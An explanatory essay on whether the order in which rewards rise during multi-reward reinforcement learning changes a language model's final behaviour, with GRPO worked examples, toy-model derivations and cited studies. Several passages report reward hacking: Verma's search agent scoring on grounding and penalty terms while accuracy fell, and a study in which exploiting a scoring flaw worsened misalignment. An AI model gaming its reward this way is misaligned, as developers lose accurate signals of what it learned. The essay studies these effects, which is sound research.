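# Whether the reward trajectory during training, and not only the final scores, shapes a model's behaviour in multi-reward reinforcement learning

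## What is a reward trajectory, and what exactly is being asked?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it produces. A language model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring rule (the reward function) gives each response a number, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually apply it late, after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and often after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Many developers now use multi-reward reinforcement learning, which combines several reward functions in the same run, for instance one that rewards correct answers and one that rewards short ones.

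Two such runs can finish with the same average scores even if one model became accurate first and brief later, and the other did the reverse. The question is whether this difference in trajectory affects how the finished models behave in ways the scores don't measure. Few experiments test this directly, and much of the difficulty is in saying precisely what such an experiment would have to show.

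### One step of training

Researchers call a language model a policy because it assigns a probability to every response it could write to a given prompt. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) lists three ingredients for training a policy by reinforcement: a base model, a reward function and a set of prompts. At each step, the current policy writes responses to some of the prompts, the reward function scores them, and the optimiser changes the policy slightly. The next step starts from the changed policy.

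With several rewards, the optimiser still needs a single number per response. The usual answer is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

Here $r_1$ to $r_n$ are the individual rewards, and the weights $w_1$ to $w_n$ set how much each one counts. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes adding weighted rewards as common practice, though its own method rescales each reward separately before adding them. The sums used in practice are often simple. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports training the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero on a reward for correct answers plus a reward for the right format, with equal weight. A reward for Indic-language training in *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) has unequal weights: the fraction of the prompt's instructions that the response satisfies,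 plus 0.3 times the share of answer words in the right script, minus 0.3 times a measure of repetition.

The optimiser then has to decide which responses to make more probable. A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares each with the rest of its group:

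$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the advantage of response $i$. Training makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero.

Suppose correctness earns 1 point and brevity 0.5, and the policy writes four responses: one correct and short (1.5 points), one correct and long (1.0), one wrong and short (0.5), and one wrong and long (0). The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.56, so the advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The update therefore mildly reinforces the long correct response.

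A policy trained only to maximize reward can drift into strange text that happens to score well, so most versions subtract a penalty from the training objective for moving away from a fixed earlier model. This reference model is usually the model as it stood after SFT. The penalty is a coefficient multiplied by the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient varies a good deal. Shao and colleagues set it to 0.04, and Guo and colleagues set it to 0.001.

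Guo and colleagues also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. A fixed reference would pull every run from the same starting model toward the same policy, but here the reference itself depended on the run's earlier training.

### The trajectory

At any step of training one can ask how well the current policy does on each reward separately. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, define this as the expected value of reward $m$ over the prompts and over the responses that the policy would write to them. Call it $\bar r_m(t)$ at step $t$. The reward trajectory is the sequence of points

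$$(\bar r_1(t), \bar r_2(t), \dots, \bar r_n(t)), \qquad t = 0, 1, \dots, T$$

and the final scores are its last point. (In much of the reinforcement learning literature "trajectory" means a single episode or response. Here it means the course of the whole run.)

With two rewards, such as accuracy and brevity, the trajectory is a curve in a plane with one reward on each axis. Suppose both range from 0 to 1, and training starts at (0.3, 0.2) and ends at (0.8, 0.7), with accuracy listed first. An accuracy-first run might pass near (0.8, 0.2), where the model solves most problems at great length, before the brevity reward shortens its solutions. A brevity-first run might pass near (0.3, 0.7), where the model gives short and mostly wrong answers, before it becomes more accurate while keeping its responses short. The two runs could produce the same policy, or quite different policies with the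 same average rewards.

Researchers already collect most of the data needed for such a plot. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) plotted saved versions of a model (checkpoints) by accuracy, response length and clarity. *MOA* (2025), a study of role-playing agents, gives the reward values of every intermediate checkpoint, two rewards at a time. Both studies aimed to find the best available trade-offs, so the order in which training reached the points mattered little.

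Near-ties also occur unintentionally. When Lu, Wang and colleagues trained one model with GRPO under two fixed weightings, one favouring accuracy and one treating all three rewards equally, the best checkpoints of both runs averaged 0.832 on accuracy. Their responses averaged 701 and 687 tokens (word pieces), and their clarity scores were 0.962 and 0.935. Matched models are models whose final scores are equal within a stated tolerance, so whether these two qualify depends on the tolerance.

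Developers control a reward trajectory only indirectly, through a reward schedule, which is a plan for which rewards count, and how much, at each stage of training. In the second reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, for example, Guo and colleagues ran 1,700 steps and added rewards based on human preferences only for the last 400, because training on them for longer led the model to exploit flaws in the reward.

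### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The accuracy-first and brevity-first models could tie on both scores and still behave differently. For example, if a question lacked a necessary fact, the accuracy-first model might ask for it while the brevity-first model guessed.

This already shows that models with equal scores can behave differently, because two averages don't determine a policy that assigns probabilities to countless responses. But it doesn't show what causes the difference. The same would be true of two models from different companies with nothing in common except their scores.

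A much stronger claim is that the route caused the difference. If training had taken the other route from the same starting model to the same final scores, the brevity-first model would have asked for the missing fact. Path dependence here means only this causal effect of the route on the final model's behaviour, with the starting model and final scores held equal.

The reward trajectory may also reflect a difference in behaviour that something else caused. Suppose the brevity-first run began from a model that already tended to guess. Guesses are short, so the brevity score would rise early, and the model might still be guessing at the end of training. The early rise would then correlate with the final guessing, but changing the reward schedule would not stop it. A change to the training setup can also make the trajectory jump, as in the published curve for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Accuracy and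 response length both jump at about step 8,200, when Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. If the model behaves differently after the jump, the longer limit is the most obvious explanation.

If the reward trajectory only reveals how a model will behave, it can still warn developers of problems. For example, a developer could spot a guessing model by its short answers early in training. If the trajectory is a cause, the developer can change the behaviour by changing the schedule. Telling these cases apart requires deliberately varying the schedule while holding the rest fixed. Each run must also be repeated with several seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), because two runs on the same schedule will differ somewhat anyway. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that previous studies established that the training path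 matters, but did not test whether models matched in behaviour still carry traces of it.

### The argument over path dependence

Path dependence has a wider meaning in the alignment literature. The LessWrong post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, by Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger, defines it as the "sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of the training process" and to its dynamics. This definition doesn't require equal scores, so a run that went badly because of a small change in settings would count.

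If path dependence is high, they argue, what a model learns early constrains what it learns later, since an early feature can fill a role and remove the pressure to develop another. Checks in the middle of training would then be good evidence about the finished model, and early interventions would be powerful, but two laboratories following almost the same recipe might get models that behave differently. If path dependence is low, the order of learning doesn't matter, and one can predict the result from the training method's general tendencies, such as a bias towards simple solutions. Mid-training checks are then no longer useful, because late reorganisation can remove whatever they detected.

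Hebbar and Hubinger took no position on which of these is true. They also described an intermediate case, in which two runs settle into different states and a component that develops later destroys both states. Two reward schedules could likewise produce a difference that is present when training stops but would have disappeared if training had continued.

Two commenters under the post disagreed more sharply. One was ready to bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures, because training results replicate so well. The other offered to take the opposite side, citing a toy two-layer network, 500 neurons wide. Adding a penalty on large weights for about the first 100 steps of training, then removing it, led the network to draw a different boundary between its two classes than it drew without the penalty. That boundary persisted for at least 5,000 steps. This commenter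 argued that a simple early nudge could change the result even if almost all random starts led to the same one. The first commenter accepted this but declined to call it path dependence, because the path makes no difference across the ordinary variation between runs.

The second commenter's sense is the relevant one for reward schedules, because a schedule is a deliberate nudge. Agreement between seeds on one schedule is little evidence of what another schedule would do. The toy network is weak evidence for the narrower claim, though, because the boundaries were compared without matching scores.

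A further reply suggested, as a hunch with a single reference, that path dependence is low for the loss (the error that training minimises) and moderate to high for particular internal representations and behaviours. If this is right, we should expect runs to agree on their final scores under either hypothesis, so their agreement should not reassure us about behaviour. Robert Kirk, another commenter, doubted that one answer covers all training methods, and Hubinger agreed. Kirk gave reinforcement learning as an example of a method with high path dependence, since different seeds often give quite different results.

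### Why reinforcement learning is the likelier place to find it

As one commenter on the same post explained, this is because a model's behaviour influences its own later training data in reinforcement learning but not in ordinary text prediction. Under SFT, the dataset is fixed regardless of what the model does. Reinforcement learning with GRPO is on-policy, meaning the model trains on responses it has just produced.

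In the worked example above, the long correct response had an advantage of +0.45 when half its group was wrong. Suppose instead that the policy has learned accuracy first, so all four responses are correct, two of them long and two short. The totals are then 1.0, 1.0, 1.5 and 1.5, and the long correct response has an advantage of −1. Training now makes that response less likely instead of more likely, although the response and the weights are the same. A policy that learned brevity first and has stopped writing long responses never samples this one, so training doesn't directly change its probability. Lu and Jiang found more generally that, because the responses come from the current policy, the same weighted sum can improve a reward early in training and damage it later, as happened to accuracy in some of their runs.

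The gap between the two kinds of data also widens as training continues. Shao and colleagues compared training on correct responses sampled once from the SFT model with training on correct responses sampled afresh from the current model. The two did about equally well at first, but fresh sampling did clearly better later, which they attributed to the growing difference between the current model and the SFT model.

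In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) compare imitation learning with GRPO. They trained small models from scratch on nine million puzzle games in which a familiar tool, such as a key for a chest, sometimes stops working and the player has to decide when to try the other tool. The models that learned by imitation copied the scripted player's habits closely, and were off by less than two percentage points on average for well-practised rules. The researchers then applied GRPO to models that had rarely seen the switch. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine test rules, 53 for all nine, and only 19 for some of them. Two runs with identical settings could end at opposite extremes. A group of responses reinforces switching only if at least one of them tries it and wins, so a few early successes lead to more attempts and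 more successes, while a run without them goes back to the familiar tool.

That result shows training history affecting behaviour, but it doesn't show path dependence between models with matched final scores. The runs that learned to switch also earned more reward, so their final scores were enough to distinguish them from the others. The experiment also used only one reward, and its largest model had 85 million parameters.

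Fixing the training data doesn't fully remove the effect of a model's history. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 trained on the same responses with the same random rewards, and the outcomes still differed, so the cause had to lie in the checkpoints themselves. A model's path through training can therefore affect later updates through the responses it goes on to write and through the parameters that the next update starts from. Fixing the responses removes only the first of these effects.

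## What can equal final scores hide?

If the reward trajectory during training affects a model's behaviour but not its final scores, it must affect something the scores don't measure. The scores are only two averages, so many differences in behaviour could leave them unchanged.

Suppose a grader marks every response from two models as correct or wrong, and as short or long. Both models average 0.6 on correctness and 0.6 on brevity, but their responses divide up differently:

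| | Correct and short | Correct but long | Wrong but short | Wrong and long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Model B | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0% |

Model A gives a correct, short answer on 60% of prompts and a long wrong answer on the rest. Model B never gives a long wrong answer, but its answers are usually either correct or short, not both. Their final scores are equal, so they count as matched at any tolerance. A is three times as useful as B if an answer has to be both correct and short to be useful, but B is the safer choice if long wrong answers do real damage.

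A and B are the two extreme cases. If $p$ is the share of responses that are both correct and short, averages of 0.6 and 0.6 require only that

$$0.6 + 0.6 - 1 \le p \le 0.6$$

so $p$ can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. (It would be 0.36 if correctness and brevity were independent.) Adding the rewards together doesn't narrow this range. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and let $s$ be 1 for a short response and 0 otherwise. The average of $w_1 c + w_2 s$ is then $0.6(w_1 + w_2)$ for both models, whatever the weights. The average of the product $cs$ does distinguish them, because it equals $p$. A developer who records only the separate averages, or only their weighted sum, can't tell which of the two models they have trained.

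### What else an average leaves out

Average scores can hide whether rewards occur together, rare extremes, results on individual prompts, how the model reached an answer, and how it behaves on prompts that no reward covers.

Average scores can hide rare, extreme behaviour. A model that writes 400 tokens in 99 of 100 responses and 10,400 tokens in the other has the same average length as a model that always writes 500. If a model does something harmful on one prompt in 1,000, this changes an average score between 0 and 1 by at most 0.001. A test with 500 random prompts has about a 61% chance of missing the behaviour.

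As for individual prompts, two models that are each right 60% of the time could be right on different prompts. By the same arithmetic as above, they might both be right on as few as 20% of them. Researchers who work on classifiers call this kind of difference multiplicity. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) gives a formal definition, in which models $h_1$ and $h_2$ exhibit multiplicity if

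$$\delta_i(h_1, h_2) \le \epsilon_i \ \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad \delta^M(h_1, h_2) > \epsilon^M$$

Each $\delta_i$ is the difference between the models on one performance measure, and $\epsilon_i$ is the tolerance for it. $\delta^M$ is the difference on any other property being compared, such as individual predictions. The amount of multiplicity varies widely. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that similarly accurate medical-image classifiers gave conflicting predictions on 1.2% of samples in a blood-cell dataset and 50% in a breast-ultrasound dataset. The classifiers for the two datasets used different network designs.

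Language models make this comparison harder because the same model can give different results when it repeats a task. When *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran AI agents on 50 tasks, the score changed on 18% to 46% of the tasks, depending on the model, yet the average over all tasks changed by 0.03 or less. Answers can also change with the prompt's format. In *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), Llama 2 13B Chat scored about 35% on a medical benchmark under every format, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points, but the fact it gave in answer changed with the format on about 60% of the questions. So disagreement between two matched models on individual prompts is evidence of a difference between them only if it exceeds the disagreement between repeated runs of the same model.

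Repeated runs can also reveal differences that an average hides. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results for 507 business tasks, each attempted 20 times by every model. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success rate, at 58.31%, but second by the estimated chance of succeeding on all 20 attempts, at 46.89%. If it had a 58% chance on every task, the second figure would be about 0.002%, so its successes must be concentrated on tasks that it completes almost every time. Another model with the same average could be unreliable on every task.

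Models with equal final scores can differ most on prompts outside the rewarded tasks, because the scores don't constrain behaviour there. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training models in an environment where they could earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The exploitation made misalignment worse on separate evaluations, and inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt openly permits the exploit, reduced the effect. The comparison groups runs by training condition, not by equal reward, so it doesn't test whether models with equal scores behave differently. It's still a good reason to look beyond the rewarded tasks, because changing the wording of the training prompts altered behaviour on quite different tasks.

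### An agent that searches and an agent that remembers

A score for the final answer doesn't show how the model reached it. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training models on a small budget, describes two equally accurate versions of a question-answering agent. One searches and answers from the results, while the other ignores the search tool and answers from memory.

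Verma presents this pair as a result but gives no accuracy figure or search count for either version, so it is best treated as an illustration. It is plausible, because a language model can answer many questions about well-known facts without looking anything up. The two agents would differ in accuracy on facts the model had never memorised, which is why Verma prefers the one that searches.

There are measurements for what came next, when Verma tried to reward the method as well as the answer. The agent was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a tool for searching Wikipedia. Its reward had five components:

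| Component | Effect on the total | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness ($F_1$) | adds 0 to 1 | overlap between the answer and the reference answer |
| Grounding ($G$) | adds | overlap between the answer and the retrieved passages |
| Cost ($C$) | subtracts | number of tool calls or turns |
| Redundancy ($D$) | subtracts | similarity between search queries |
| Invalid actions ($M$) | subtracts | malformed tool calls |

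Verma first combined them in a linear sum:

$$R = F_1 + w_g G - w_c C - w_r D - w_a M$$

Every term here applies whether or not the answer is right. An agent that makes one well-formed search and copies a wrong answer from the results still receives the grounding reward and avoids most of the penalties.

At step 500, the training score was rising and accuracy on held-out questions averaged about 26.8%. By step 1,000, the training score had reached about 0.50, but held-out accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. The grounding measure was about 88%. At step 1,302 the run collapsed, with responses growing until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

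Verma's explanation is that the agent hacked the reward, learning to score well on grounding and the other behavioural terms because they were easier to improve than correctness. The figures broadly fit this, but Verma describes an agent that searched a lot, whereas the recorded rate at step 1,000 was about one query per question. That looks more like an agent avoiding the penalty on tool calls.

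The size of the fall in accuracy is also uncertain. Verma doesn't state how many questions he used for these averages, and early in the project he tested on only about 36 per dataset. At that size, the 95% margin of error for a single dataset is up to 16 percentage points. Averaging over several datasets narrows it, but chance could still account for part of a 6.9-point fall. Even with 500 questions per dataset, two evaluations of one later checkpoint gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, a discrepancy Verma has not resolved. Two models can therefore hardly count as matched unless they were evaluated on exactly the same test.

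This was a single run measured at different times, so it contains no matched pair. It does show how little a total reveals about the individual rewards. A total of 0.50 could be 0.45 for correctness and 0.05 for everything else, or 0.30 for correctness and 0.20 for everything else. Models' scores are therefore usefully equal only if they match on each reward separately, and on held-out benchmarks as well as in training.

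### Rewarding good behaviour only when the answer is right

Verma's remedy was a correctness gate, which multiplies the four behavioural terms by a number that depends on how correct the answer is:

$$R = F_1 + g(F_1)\,(w_g G - w_c C - w_r D - w_a M), \qquad g(F_1) = \frac{F_1}{1 + e^{-F_1}}$$

The gate $g$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer and rises smoothly to 0.731 for a perfect one. Suppose the behavioural terms add up to 0.4:

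| Correctness ($F_1$) | Gate | Reward under the linear sum | Reward with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.40 | 1.29 |

A wrong answer can no longer earn reward for looking well researched, but it can't lose any either, because the penalties are inside the brackets too. A wrong answer after ten repetitive searches scores 0, the same as a wrong answer after one. If the model is wrong nearly every time, almost all its responses score 0, so GRPO has few score differences to learn from. Verma recommends SFT or partial credit first in that situation.

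With this smooth gate, unlike a simple on-off switch, a partly correct answer earns partial credit for good behaviour, so the agent has some incentive to ground its answers before it gets them fully right. Verma prefers the smooth gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that is a weaker reason, since GRPO never differentiates the reward.

The gate also separates the two models from the start of this section. If correctness is the gated reward and brevity is the only behavioural term, with a weight of 1, model A averages $0.6 + 0.731 \times 0.6 \approx 1.04$ and model B averages $0.6 + 0.731 \times 0.2 \approx 0.75$. They tied before because, unlike a product, a sum doesn't depend on whether the two successes occur together. Other differences would remain hidden, such as which prompts each model gets right.

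Other developers have arrived at similar designs, including length rewards that apply only to correct answers. *LexiHorizon* (2026) describes a search agent that receives a bonus for making more searches, whereas Verma's agent receives a penalty. Its reward function multiplies the bonus by the answer's accuracy score, so extra searches earn nothing when the answer is wrong.

How much of the improvement comes from the gate is less clear. Verma reports that the hacking stopped, and completed four comparisons (ablations) that each changed one part of the design:

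- With correctness as the only reward, the agent searched excessively and training collapsed; Verma stopped the run at about step 600.
- With a linear sum instead of the gate, training survived but the results were worse.
- With a gate fixed at a constant value, the results were the worst of the structural changes.
- Without Clip-Cov, which limits updates on tokens where the model is becoming certain too quickly, training survived but accuracy swung up and down.

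The runs that each remove one component are unfinished. The one without grounding ran out of memory at about step 618, Verma paused the one without the cost penalty at about step 250, and the one without the redundancy penalty had not started. So there is reasonable evidence for having a gate, but little evidence of what each behavioural term contributes.

The run with the linear sum did not collapse, which suggests that a linear reward alone was not enough to cause the earlier collapse at step 1,302. Verma concludes that the gate improves the quality of training but is not needed to prevent collapse. Whatever the exact cause, this comparison is between different rewards. It shows that changing the reward changes the outcome, but it does not test whether reaching the same scores by another route does.

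Even a complete reward trajectory may not show a change in behaviour as it happens. In a later series of four runs, which rescaled the reward components separately before combining them, Verma found that the number of turns per question became erratic about 15 steps before the reward fell. During those steps the reward curve looked normal, although the agent's strategy was already breaking down. Two runs with the same reward curve could therefore differ in behaviour during training.

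### Better at the task, worse at each step

A similar gap can open between success on a whole task and the quality of the steps within it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tracked both during training. In one of their tasks, DeepCoder-MT, the model submits a program, sees its test results, and can revise it, with up to ten turns in total. Training rewarded only success on the whole task.

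To measure individual steps, the researchers collected 512 intermediate situations from the base model's attempts at held-out tasks. The model at each checkpoint wrote eight possible next programs for every situation, and each program's score was the share of tests it passed. Over training, the whole-task reward rose by 0.331 while the average reward per step fell by 0.097.

The situations stayed the same throughout, so the fall can't be a result of the model getting itself into harder ones. But these situations all come from the base model, so they may not be typical of what the trained model encounters in its own attempts.

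Further tests suggest that training mostly improved recovery from mistakes. In a broader set of situations, half from the base model's attempts and half from the trained model's, the trained model had the better next step only 46.8% of the time. Zhu and colleagues then had a smaller model damage the programs, and kept the cases where the damaged version failed more tests. Starting from these damaged programs, the trained model had the better next step 67.3% of the time and solved 38.5% of the tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model. The reward for the whole task is the same whether the model gets a program right immediately or fixes it on the ninth turn, but a user who has only one or two attempts would notice the difference.

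These comparisons are between a model before and after training, so the scores are not equal. But Zhu and colleagues also trained models that come much closer to a match. One version of Qwen3-8B always had the full turn limit during training. Another, trained with a method they call BudgetMix, had a limit that varied at random from task to task, between a tenth of the turns and all of them. The algorithm and the other training settings were the same. The table gives the percentage of DeepCoder-MT tasks that each model solved at least once in eight attempts:

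| Turns allowed in the test | Base model | Trained with the full limit | Trained with varied limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 42.8 | 31.5 | 45.5 |
| 50% | 51.6 | 54.5 | 59.8 |
| 75% | 54.6 | 60.8 | 64.6 |
| 100% | 56.8 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

With all ten turns available, the two trained models are 0.3 points apart and would count as equal on most benchmarks. With a quarter of the turns, they are 14 points apart, and the model trained with the full limit does worse than it did before training. Zhu and colleagues made the same comparison for 24 pairs, one for each combination of two model sizes, three training algorithms and four tasks. In every pair, the gap was at most 2.5 points with all the turns and at least 4.5 points with a quarter of them.

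Other test conditions can matter just as much, so a tie under one set of conditions is weak evidence of a tie under another. Verma found that a 14-billion-parameter model beat its base model by 16.7 points when both always chose the most probable next token, but trailed it by 23.6 points when both could reason at length before answering.

The BudgetMix results are the strongest evidence here that nearly equal scores can hide a large and consistent difference in behaviour. They are not evidence of path dependence, because only the varied-limit models had been trained to work with few turns. To test for path dependence, both runs would need the same mixture of turn limits in a different order, and would still have to finish with equal scores. Verma's comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the path either, because the gate changed what the agent was rewarded for.

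## In theory, when does the route change the destination?

Real training runs rarely differ only in their reward trajectory, but in a small mathematical model one can change the reward schedule and keep everything else the same. Whether the trajectory changes the final policy then depends on whether more than one policy is compatible with the final scores, and whether training fully reaches the policy that the objective favours.

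### Two rewards that share a parameter

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, studied one of the smallest cases in which two rewards can get in each other's way. There are two kinds of prompt and two possible answers. Answer 1 earns a point on the first kind of prompt, and answer 2 earns a point on the second. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities of the right answer on each kind, which are also the two average rewards. The policy has three parameters:

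$$J_1 = \sigma(\theta_1 + \theta_3), \qquad J_2 = \sigma(\theta_2 - \theta_3), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ each apply to one kind of prompt, while $\theta_3$ is a general leaning towards answer 1. Raising $\theta_3$ increases the first reward and decreases the second.

Write $g_1$ for $J_1(1-J_1)$ and $g_2$ for $J_2(1-J_2)$. If training follows the exact gradient of $J_1 + J_2$ in very small steps, the scores change as follows:

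$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = 2g_1^2 - g_1 g_2, \qquad \frac{dJ_2}{dt} = 2g_2^2 - g_1 g_2$$

The first term in each equation is the rate at which a reward raises its own score, and the second is the rate at which the other reward lowers that score through $\theta_3$. If $J_1 = 0.1$ and $J_2 = 0.3$, then $g_1 = 0.09$ and $g_2 = 0.21$. This gives $dJ_1/dt = 0.0162 - 0.0189 = -0.0027$ and $dJ_2/dt = 0.0882 - 0.0189 = 0.0693$ (author's calculation), so the first score falls even though training rewards it.

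Schaul and colleagues call a region winner-take-all if one score rises there while every other score stalls or falls. Such regions are common when both scores start low. If all directions away from (0, 0) are equally likely, about 59% of the starting points near that corner lie in such a region.

A plateau usually follows. As $J_2$ approaches 1, the factor $J_2(1-J_2)$ shrinks and the interference fades, but by then $J_1$ may be tiny. The push on $J_1$ from its own reward is proportional to $J_1^2$, so at $J_1 = 0.01$ it is about 0.0002. The policy almost never answers the first kind of prompt correctly, so it almost never earns the reward it needs to learn from. Among runs whose two scores initially summed to 0.2, about half hit a plateau that made learning at least ten times slower than necessary. With eight rewards instead of two, most runs learned the later ones one at a time, and each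 plateau was much longer than the last.

Supervised learning has no such plateaus, even with the same shared parameter and the same conflict between the gradients, because the training examples contain the right answer whether or not the model would have produced it. The size of each reward's gradient is proportional to $1-J$ instead of $J(1-J)$, so a low score no longer slows learning. At the same point, (0.1, 0.3), both scores rise, at rates of 0.099 and 0.105 (author's calculation from the supervised equations). A score can still fall under supervised learning, but only if it is well ahead of the other.

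So far, the route affects only how long training takes. The corners (0, 1) and (1, 0) are saddle points, so training can slow down near them but does not converge there. If both scores start strictly between 0 and 1, both eventually approach 1.

### Equal scores, equal parameters

In this model, the route has no lasting effect even if training stops early. The first reward always moves the parameters in the direction $(1, 0, 1)$, and the second always moves them in the direction $(0, 1, -1)$. A reward schedule changes only the size and timing of these updates.

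Let $A$ and $B$ be the total pushes from the two rewards over a whole run, and let $L = \log\frac{J}{1-J}$ be the log-odds of a right answer. From the formulas for $J_1$ and $J_2$,

$$\Delta L_1 = 2A - B, \qquad \Delta L_2 = 2B - A$$

Solving these two equations gives $A = (2\Delta L_1 + \Delta L_2)/3$ and $B = (\Delta L_1 + 2\Delta L_2)/3$. Two runs with the same start and the same final scores therefore have the same $A$ and $B$, and so the same values for all three parameters (author's calculation).

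Suppose each run trains on one reward alone and then on the other alone, stopping when both scores are 0.9 (author's calculation):

| Schedule | Start | After the first stage | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward, then second | (0.1, 0.3) | (0.997, 0.008) | (0.9, 0.9) |
| Second reward, then first | (0.1, 0.3) | (0.003, 0.998) | (0.9, 0.9) |

These reward trajectories are very different, and the detours lengthen training. Raising $J_2$ to 0.9 takes about 72 units of training time from 0.008, compared with about 8 from its original value of 0.3. But the finished models are identical, even on prompts that no reward covers. On an unfamiliar third kind of prompt, the choice of answer would depend only on $\theta_3$. If $\theta_3$ started at 0, both models would choose answer 1 with probability 0.61.

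Near the top of the scale, a small difference in score can hide a large difference in log-odds. Suppose one run from the same start stops at (0.99, 0.999) and another at (0.999, 0.99). On most benchmarks these models would count as matched, but on the unfamiliar prompt the first chooses answer 1 with probability 0.42 and the second with probability 0.77 (author's calculation). This gap reflects a difference in final scores, but an experimenter who treats scores within one percentage point as equal could easily mistake it for path dependence.

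The result also relies on the two directions staying fixed. Adam, the optimiser that most language-model developers use, rescales the update to each parameter separately, which is enough to break it. In a large network, the direction of each reward's push depends on what the network has already learned. (There is some evidence that language models change almost linearly during reinforcement learning, so the fixed-direction case may be less remote than it looks.)

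### Two right answers

Equal scores are weaker evidence of equal behaviour when two different responses earn the same reward. For example, a question-answering agent might have three options for a given prompt: (*a*) search and answer correctly, (*b*) answer correctly from memory, or (*c*) give a wrong answer. The starting probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the final score is accuracy, the total probability of *a* and *b*.

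Each option $i$ has an adjustable number $\eta_i$, called a logit, and its probability $\pi_i$ is proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, derive how exact gradient training changes the logits:

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar R)$$

Here $r_i$ is the option's reward and $\bar R$ is the policy's current average reward. Two options with the same reward have the same advantage, but the more probable one gets a larger update because the policy chooses it more often. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that if two options tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with the higher probability keeps increasing its lead.

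Now compare two schedules. One rewards every correct answer from the start. The other rewards only *a* until its probability reaches 0.95, and then rewards every correct answer. Both runs stop at 99% accuracy (author's calculation from the equations of Barzdukas and colleagues):

| | *a*: search | *b*: memory | *c*: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Every correct answer earns reward throughout | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
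| Only *a* earns reward at first | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The two agents are equally accurate, but one answers from memory on about one in six prompts and the other on about one in 76. If the facts changed after training, the first agent would make far more mistakes.

The figures come from the change of variables $v_i = e^{-\eta_i}$, with starting values of 3.33, 5 and 2. The difference between the $v$ values of two equally rewarded options stays constant. The product of all three values also stays constant, because the logit updates add up to zero. These two constants and the stopping point determine the final probabilities.

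Rewarding both correct answers from the start doesn't preserve *b* indefinitely. At 99.9% accuracy, the split between *a* and *b* is 0.93 to 0.07. Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether one of the tied options eventually takes all the probability. With exact gradients, *a* does, because the product of the $v$ values is constant (author's calculation). As $v_c$ grows without limit, $v_a$ must shrink to zero, while $v_b$ stays 1.67 above it.

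This drift depends on the optimiser. Barzdukas and colleagues show that equally rewarded options keep their original ratio under natural gradient ascent, which corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the probabilities. Rewarding both correct answers would then keep *a* and *b* at 3 to 2. Rewarding *a* alone first would still leave it with a probability of about 0.975 (author's calculation), because rewarding both afterwards would preserve the ratio reached in the first stage.

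### Why the tie needs a missing score

The example is imperfect evidence for path dependence because the second schedule used a reward for searching that the final score leaves out. If the developer had recorded that reward too, the two agents would have scored 0.82 and 0.98 on it and would not have counted as matched.

This holds more generally for a single prompt, a policy with one logit per option, and exact gradients in very small steps. If two runs from the same start have equal final scores on every reward that either schedule used, they end with the same policy (author's calculation). Under any schedule,

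$$v_i = v_i(0) + s - \sum_m T_m\, r_m(i)$$

where $T_m$ measures the total push from reward $m$, and $s$ is the same for all options. Suppose two runs end with policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that have the same average on every reward. Then

$$\sum_i (\pi_i - \pi'_i)(v_i - v'_i) = 0$$

because each part of $v_i - v'_i$ is either the same for all options or a multiple of one of the rewards. But $\pi_i$ is proportional to $1/v_i$, and the product of the $v$ values is the same in both runs. The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means then makes the sum negative unless $\pi = \pi'$.

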